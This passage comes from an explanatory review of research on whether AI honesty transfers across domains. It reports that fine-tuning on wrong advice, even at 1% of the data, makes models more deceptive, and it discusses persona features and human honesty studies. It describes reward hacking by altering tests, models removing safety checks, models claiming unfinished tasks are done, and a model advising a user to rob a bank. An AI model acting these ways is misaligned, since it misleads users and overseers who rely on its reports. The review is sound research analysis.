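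The clearest results came from additional training sets on law and finance. The table gives honesty scores on supplied facts, where higher is more honest:

| Model | Original | After correct legal advice | After severely wrong legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 65.7 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.1 | 39.1 | 9.5 |

Wrong financial advice had a similar effect. These domains may partly overlap with the test, since bad legal advice can include telling people to conceal things, and some of the test scenarios involve companies with something to hide.

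The other scenario types tell a less tidy story. These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores after medical training:

| Training | Supplied facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 44.1 | 50.0 |
| Correct medical advice | 74.5 | 85.6 | 14.6 |
| Severely wrong medical advice | 32.5 | 98.4 | 9.4 |

Training on wrong advice lowered honesty about supplied facts. However, training on either wrong or correct advice raised the disinformation score, and training on correct advice alone caused most of the drop on statistics. The disinformation scores may have risen because the fine-tuned models no longer wrote the kind of text the prompts asked for. In any case, a comparison with only the original model could not have separated the effect of the errors in the advice from changes that any fine-tuning might cause.

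On DeceptionBench, Llama's deception rate was 22% after training on correct medical advice and 34% after training on severely wrong advice. For code, the two rates were 25% and 27%. With 180 scenarios, each rate has a margin of error of about six points, so the difference for code could easily be due to chance.

### One bad example in a hundred

Hu and colleagues also mixed bad medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. Adding about 100 bad examples (1%) lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on supplied facts by a quarter compared with the original model, and by over 30% compared with a copy trained only on the ordinary examples.

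Llama was less sensitive to the bad advice. Its score was 62.8 after ordinary examples alone and 50.4 with 1% bad advice, still slightly above the original model's 47.8. With 2% it fell to 43.1. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change.

DeceptionBench gives much weaker evidence about small amounts of bad advice. Adding 2% bad advice raised Qwen's deception rate from 18.9% to 22.8%, a difference of seven scenarios. When Hu and colleagues used a different set of ordinary instructions, the same share didn't raise the rate. Llama's rate didn't clearly increase until the share reached 30%, and at 50% it was almost back to where it started.

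Bad data can also come from users. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between an AI therapist and users with various problems, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wants to start drinking again. Some simulated users were biased toward answers that supported what they already wanted to do. The researchers then trained the assistant on the conversations users rated most highly.

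| Share of biased users | Deception rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

The paper emphasises the result at 10%, but that increase is about five scenarios. The rise at 50% and above is more convincing. This experiment is close to training on rule B (the checker's approval), with the user as the checker. It suggests that rewarding approval in therapy can make a model more deceptive elsewhere.

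### Larger models and matched controls

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on four larger open-weight models, with 27 to 235 billion parameters. All four became more dishonest after training on wrong answers, and subtle errors often had as large an effect as severe ones. When 1% of the training data was bad medical advice, dishonesty about supplied facts was about 30 points higher than in the original model for Qwen3-235B and 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. Reducing the share of bad data from 50% to 1% reduced dishonesty only modestly.

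This replication comes from the same laboratory, shares some authors, and uses the same training data, so it is not an independent check. The increases are also measured against the original models, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used better controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight models on each of 13 bad datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. They removed test questions whose subject matched the training data, then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, using 400 MASK prompts for deception.

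Each change is a fraction of the gap between the model's initial deception rate and 100%. On average, training on bad data raised deception by 0.43, while good data lowered it by 0.11. A model that initially lied on half the prompts would lie on about 71% after bad data and 44% after good data. The increase was nearly as large when the prompt supplied the fact (0.40) as when the model had to recall it (0.45), so forgetting facts can't explain most of it.

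The deception scores are noisy, because the two models that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human annotator. But both graders judged the good and bad copies in the same way, so it is hard to attribute a gap this large to grading noise. Another limitation is that each model was trained only once on each dataset.

### A persona that any domain can move

Jagadeesh and colleagues explain the spread of good behaviour by proposing that training strengthens one of the characters, or personas, a model has already learned. This can also account for the spread of bad behaviour. Bad medical advice fits an untrustworthy character better than a careful one, so training on it strengthens a character that also behaves badly outside medicine. On this view, one internal variable determines how trustworthy the model's current character is, and training in any domain can change it.

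In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such a variable in GPT-4o. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned the model on wrong answers to one subject at a time. Fine-tuning on any one subject made the model broadly misaligned. For example, after training on wrong answers about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

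To find what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then:

1. measured which features became more active after the bad training;
2. steered the model along the 1,000 features that had increased most, to see which ones changed its behaviour;
3. read the texts that activated the most influential features.

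The most influential feature responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other top features relate to sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, including ones for deception and manipulation. They could also steer the models toward or away from misalignment.

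The persona explanation predicts that transfer doesn't depend on which subject comes first, and that the effects of good training should spread as those of bad training do. Domingues and colleagues' matched controls fit this prediction, as do the gains from beneficial training described earlier. The explanation also predicts that data revealing a bad character should do more damage than data that are merely wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this result from an experiment that used incorrect advice as the comparison.

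### How much bad data should matter

To apply this explanation to mixed data, suppose a truthful character gives wrong answers 5% of the time and an unreliable one 80% of the time. Each wrong answer in training then favours the unreliable character by a factor of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each right answer favours the truthful one by a factor of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The two effects balance when about 36% of the answers are wrong, so a long series of examples with a smaller share of wrong answers favours the truthful character.

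Wang and colleagues found that broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, before the model's answers showed any misalignment.

On this calculation, 1% bad data should have no effect. Hu and colleagues' result is still compatible with the calculation if the other 99% of their data carries little information about character. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers to the same kinds of question, whereas Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice with general instructions. A liar and an honest person might respond identically to a general instruction, such as a request to shorten a paragraph. If this explanation is right, adding correct answers to questions on which a dishonest model would have lied dilutes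 bad answers better than adding ordinary data.

The speed of recovery is harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, it would take more than 10,000 right answers to outweigh 6,000 wrong ones. Yet Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, and a similar number of correct health answers left only 0.5%. So the variable seems to behave more like a setting that recent training can change than a running total of the evidence. If honest behaviour depends on the same setting, a little bad training could also undo a developer's earlier work.

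Recovery was also incomplete. Some kinds of misbehaviour stayed above their original level. Retraining on health advice suppressed the general change, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

### Where one variable is not enough

Evidence against a single variable would be training that changes one kind of dishonesty and leaves another alone. Domingues and colleagues found several cases:

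- After bad training, models denied facts under pressure much more often, but they were no more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user asked "Are you sure?"
- Gemma-4-31B's deception score rose by 0.43, while its average change across all eight kinds of misbehaviour was only 0.08.
- Training on wrong mathematics left models with a score of zero on the standard questions about broad misalignment, but raised deception by 0.31.

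They also looked for common patterns across all 104 combinations of model and dataset. After they removed each dataset's average effect, one pattern accounted for 77.5% of the remaining variation and affected all eight behaviours in the same direction. A shared persona would explain this pattern well, but so would some models learning more than others from the same training. One of the eight models hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method did not modify most of its layers that combine information across the text. Deception dominated the next pattern, which accounted for 9.8%.

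Steering experiments also suggest that honesty is partly separate from other good behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods. A sarcasm feature did make it state more falsehoods. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards honesty raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 54% to between 76% and 81%, but helped less on statistics than on known or supplied facts. There may be a shared honesty variable that affects some situations much more than others.

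Another possibility is that training on harmful data damages the model's ability to play characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on such data answered questionnaires less consistently when asked to play the same role repeatedly, and gave more extreme ratings. A model that can no longer keep its characters apart might lie more often without having adopted a stable dishonest character.

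### Cheating without a dishonest character

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated, for example by altering the tests a program is supposed to pass. Wang and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to do this on about 80% of its programming tasks, and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of such cheating. Both models scored 0% on the researchers' measure of broad misalignment.

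Both models nevertheless became more deceptive. They more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks when doing so helped them meet a goal. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, but o3-mini did not. Steering GPT-4o along a feature for characters who deceive each other increased its false answers about tools, while steering it along the toxic persona feature did not. A model can therefore become less honest outside programming without acquiring the toxic persona behind emergent misalignment.

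The researchers who trained models to guess an author's gender, as described earlier, also observed in 2026 that models in everyday use oversell their work, say a task is finished when it isn't, and exploit tests. When someone points this out, the models tend to act embarrassed and then do it again, while a person might become defensive or start covering their tracks. This favours the habit account, because a model with a general disposition to deceive should also try to hide its cheating. The observation is informal, though, and users notice only the cheating that a model has failed to hide.

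The same researchers also tried to make a model generally deceptive by training it on 34 persuasive wrong answers about an author's gender, although a probe could often recover the right answer from the model's activations. The model became slightly less honest about censored topics, but its MASK score didn't change. With so few answers, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of training on thousands.

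Neither finding rules out the persona explanation. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. But developers can't use a theory that allows any mixture of honest and dishonest behaviour to identify which situations to worry about. To be useful here, the theory would have to predict which kinds of dishonesty should change together.

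### From deliberate errors to ordinary data

The matched comparisons show that training on wrong answers in one subject can make a model less honest in others, and that the content of the answers matters. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Most of the bad datasets consist of thousands of similar, deliberately wrong answers written by a language model, and researchers used them for a short period at the end of training.

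Real human mistakes seem to be less harmful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect mathematics solutions and insecure code written by people. As long as the model remained coherent, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. However, they measured malicious and illegal advice, which can miss a large change in honesty, as the result for synthetic mathematics shows. MASK scores for models trained on real human mistakes would be more informative.

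A well-meaning checker's mistakes may also do less harm than deliberately bad advice, because the model may believe the same errors. The 1% result is therefore a reason to look for answers that a model would recognise as false or harmful, but it doesn't imply that one honest error in a hundred will make a model deceptive.

These experiments also can't show how much more honest a developer could make a model by training it on correct answers. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, bad data increased deception about four times as much as good data reduced it. But the models already gave mostly good answers before this training, so they had little to learn from the good data.

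## Consistency of honesty across situations in models and in people

Researchers can train a model on false medical advice and then test its answers about law. Psychologists can't run a comparable experiment on people, but they have long asked whether honesty is one disposition or a set of habits. They measure the honesty of the same people in many situations and check whether the scores correlate. Recent comparisons of released models use the same approach.

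### Telling a trait from a habit

Suppose 100 pupils mark their own spelling tests and later keep their own scores in a game. If honesty is a trait, the pupils who add most to their spelling marks should also tend to add most to their game scores. If it is a set of habits, knowing who cheated at spelling should barely help predict who cheats in the game. The correlation between the amounts pupils add in the two tasks is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls perfectly in step as the other rises.

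Correlation does not measure how tempting each situation is. If every pupil cheats 20 points more in the game than in spelling, the correlation between the two is still 1. So differences in how often models lied across Hopkins and colleagues' settings are not evidence against a single disposition.

Consistency across situations is also different from stability over time. A child who cheats on every spelling test for three years but never in games is stable but inconsistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* explains, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris accepted that many people have "local" traits, restricted to narrow situations, but denied that most people have global ones. A model's honesty is a global trait on the single-disposition account and a collection of local traits on the habit account.

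### Deceit in schoolchildren

In studies published from 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at home, in games and in athletic contests. In one method, the researchers secretly copied pupils' test answers, then had the pupils mark their own papers with an answer key. Comparing each paper with its copy showed which answers a pupil had changed.

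Hartshorne and May found a correlation of only about 0.20 between children's honesty scores in any two situations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the more honest of two children in one situation would also be the more honest in another about 56% of the time. The researchers concluded that honesty consisted mainly of specific habits, and later sceptics about moral character have relied on their result.

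Reanalyses of the data, including one by Roger Burton in 1963, found a modest general factor, a common tendency that affected behaviour across the tests, alongside influences specific to each test. A correlation of 0.20 is consistent with such a factor, partly because a single test measures a child's honesty poorly. A pupil may resist cheating because the teacher is standing nearby, or cheat because the questions happen to be hard.

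Averaging over many tests cancels much of this noise. If the tests have an average correlation of r, the average of k tests should correlate with the average of k other tests of the same kind at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.20, this gives:

| Tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
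| 9 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Both columns follow from the same 0.20, though the middle one looks like strong evidence for a trait and the last one looks like evidence for habits. With enough tests, a researcher can learn which children are more honest on the whole, but still can't reliably predict what one child will do in one new situation. A developer who wants to know whether a model will be truthful about law in particular has the second problem, which is harder.

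### Adults in similar situations

Adults look much more consistent when the situations are similar. The University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024) describes research that measured dishonesty three times, up to three years apart. In every task, people could profit by lying, and nobody could prove that a particular person had lied.

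In a common task of this type, people roll a die in private and earn money if they report a six. If half report a six, when only a sixth should have rolled one, about 40% of those who didn't must have lied. Researchers can't tell which ones, so they need a statistical model to estimate how consistent individuals are, and the Marburg study developed a new one.

It also varied the task, the size of the incentive, and whether lying earned money or avoided tedious work. Dishonesty was strongly consistent in most cases. But every task offered a private chance to lie for gain, whereas Hartshorne and May compared much more varied temptations. Lie detectors also carried over best between similar kinds of lie.

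People also rate their own truthfulness differently from moment to moment, and tend to rate it lower when they are trying to avoid disapproval. Sycophantic models respond to a similar pressure.

### Thirteen OpenAI models

Before their training experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 tests of alignment, meaning roughly whether a model behaves as people would want. The tests covered deception, factual accuracy, sycophancy, cheating at programming tasks and compliance with harmful requests, among other things. For each pair of tests, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on the two.

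They also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. They left out each test in turn and used the component calculated from the remaining tests to predict the models' ranking on it. To find out what chance alone would produce, they shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times.

| Measure | Original scores | After removing general capability | Range expected by chance, original scores |
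|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation between tests | 0.107 | 0.063 | −0.019 to 0.029 |
| Variance explained by first component | 28.2% | 28.8% | 15.3% to 20.8% |
| Correlation of predicted and actual ranking on an omitted test | 0.288 | 0.165 | −0.098 to 0.097 |

So the tests have something in common, but not much. With a correlation of 0.107, if one of two models did better on one test, it would also do better on another about 54% of the time. The prediction of omitted tests adds little independent support, because the mean correlation already implies it. By the arithmetic used for the schoolchildren, the average of 32 tests with a mean correlation of 0.107 should have a correlation of about 0.29 with another test, almost exactly what the researchers found.

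The first component does not measure how general good behaviour is either, because it can include tests on which models' scores move in opposite directions. Such tests increase the component's share of the variance but lower the mean correlation. That may be why removing the effect of capability cut the mean correlation by about 40% but left the component's share almost unchanged.

Many of the 33 tests don't measure honesty, so a low average correlation could hide a stronger link among those that do. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait score, which combines truthfulness with six other traits, had a mean correlation of 0.25 with the other tests, but it correlated at 0.85 with a test of factual accuracy and 0.84 with a test of deception. These two correlations are the best evidence in the data for a broad disposition that includes honesty.

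That disposition may not be specific to honesty, though. Of the seven traits, planning that takes account of risks correlated most closely with the deception test (0.91), and making assumptions and uncertainty visible correlated most closely with factual accuracy (0.93). This would fit a generally careful character at least as well as a separate trait of truthfulness, although with so few models the order of the traits could easily be due to chance.

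Tests meant to measure the same behaviour didn't always correlate either. Two tests of sycophancy correlated strongly, as did two tests of whether models notice missing information, but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not. Reward hacking may therefore depend on the type of task, much as a child's cheating did.

### Why these models are weak evidence

With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95, even if the models were unrelated to one another. Selecting the highest of many correlations also exaggerates it. With 13 models and 32 unrelated tests, the highest correlation with a given score would typically be about 0.6 by chance.

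The models are also closely related, since one company built them all and several are variants of the same generation. Two variants that behave almost identically on every test provide little more information than one model. Shuffling the models' scores as if they were independent therefore underestimates how often such results would arise by chance.

General capability could also produce correlations without any common disposition. A more capable model knows more facts, so it makes fewer false claims, and it may also better understand what a deception test measures. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured capability with tests of science, mathematics and programming, then removed the part of each alignment score that capability predicted. The remaining correlations were weaker but still above chance. Deception, factual accuracy and the trait score still contributed to the first component in the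 same direction.

This adjustment doesn't control for everything that changes between model generations. Trait scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI may have improved its training against both made-up facts and deception over the same period. Newer models would then rank higher on both tests even if each improvement had required its own training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to this set of models.

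Comparing models from many developers would help with some of these problems and would also cover a wider range of behaviour. Models from one company may differ too little in honesty for a common tendency to stand out from the noise. This is one reason not to conclude from the figures 0.107 and 0.20 that models are less consistent than children.

### Does a model that guesses in one subject guess in others?

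In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. They instructed the models to admit when they didn't know an answer. They defined the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly.

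The hallucination rate separates readiness to guess from lack of knowledge. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its rate was 26%. Models clearly differ in how readily they guess, which raises the question of whether those differences hold across subjects.

At first sight they don't. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. However, these rankings use the Omniscience Index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which mixes knowledge with guessing. In the following example, a model always answers what it knows, and all its guesses are wrong:

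| Subject | Questions it knows | Share of the rest on which it guesses | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Health | 20% | 50% | −20 |
| Health, with less guessing | 20% | 25% | 0 |

The index differs by 30 points between law and health even though the model is equally likely to guess in both. The fact that different models rank first in different subjects therefore doesn't show that their honesty about what they don't know varies by subject.

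The same problem affects comparisons over time. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in 2025, at 4.8. By September 2026 the best was 44, for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AA-Omniscience*, the current results page of Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and answered 67% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly. It therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 73% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher index because it knew more, even though it was more inclined to guess.

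*HalluHard* (2026) tested whether guessing varies by subject. It asked models short questions in the arts, geography, history, research and science, some about obscure but real things and others about things that don't exist. Hallucination did not appear to depend on the subject. In the arts and research, however, models did better on questions about invented things, which they were more likely to decline to answer, than on questions about obscure real ones. The paper suggests that models guess when asked about obscure things because the guess has some chance of being right.

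A model that guesses about obscure history will probably guess about obscure science too, but it may well decline to answer a question about an invented painting. If guessing is a habit, the type of question seems to trigger it more than the subject does. Training a model to abstain only on questions about invented items might therefore do little to reduce guessing about facts it has only partly learned.

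This evidence would be stronger if it included each model's hallucination rate in each subject, because history and science could have the same average rate even if one model guessed mostly in history and another mostly in science. Researchers could then compare those of Jackson and colleagues' 36 models that know about the same amount, and see whether the same ones guess most in all six subjects.

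### Scores can move together without transfer

Even a perfect correlation between models' honesty scores in two domains wouldn't show that training in one affects the other. Suppose one developer trains a model to be honest about both health and law, using separate data for each, and another developer doesn't train for honesty in either. The first model will score higher in both subjects, so the scores will be correlated, but training it on health alone might have had no effect on its honesty about law.

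Honesty training can also transfer between subjects when models' scores in those subjects are only weakly correlated. If training in any subject improves honesty in all of them, and every developer does about the same amount, the models will have almost the same general honesty, and their rankings will depend on small differences specific to each subject. This may partly explain why Jagadeesh and colleagues found such weak correlations between tests even though training improved scores on most of their evaluations. Their training experiments, which compared matched models, are better evidence of transfer than the correlations are.

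Correlations between domains are more useful for choosing among existing models than for predicting the effects of training. If models that guess less about chemistry also guess less about law, a law firm can use chemistry scores to choose a model, whatever the reason for the link. But a developer who then trains a model specifically on chemistry may raise its chemistry score without changing whatever made the other models better at both. Similarly, if a school rewarded honest marking in spelling, its pupils might mark their spelling more honestly, but Hartshorne and May's correlations would not show whether they had also become more honest in games.
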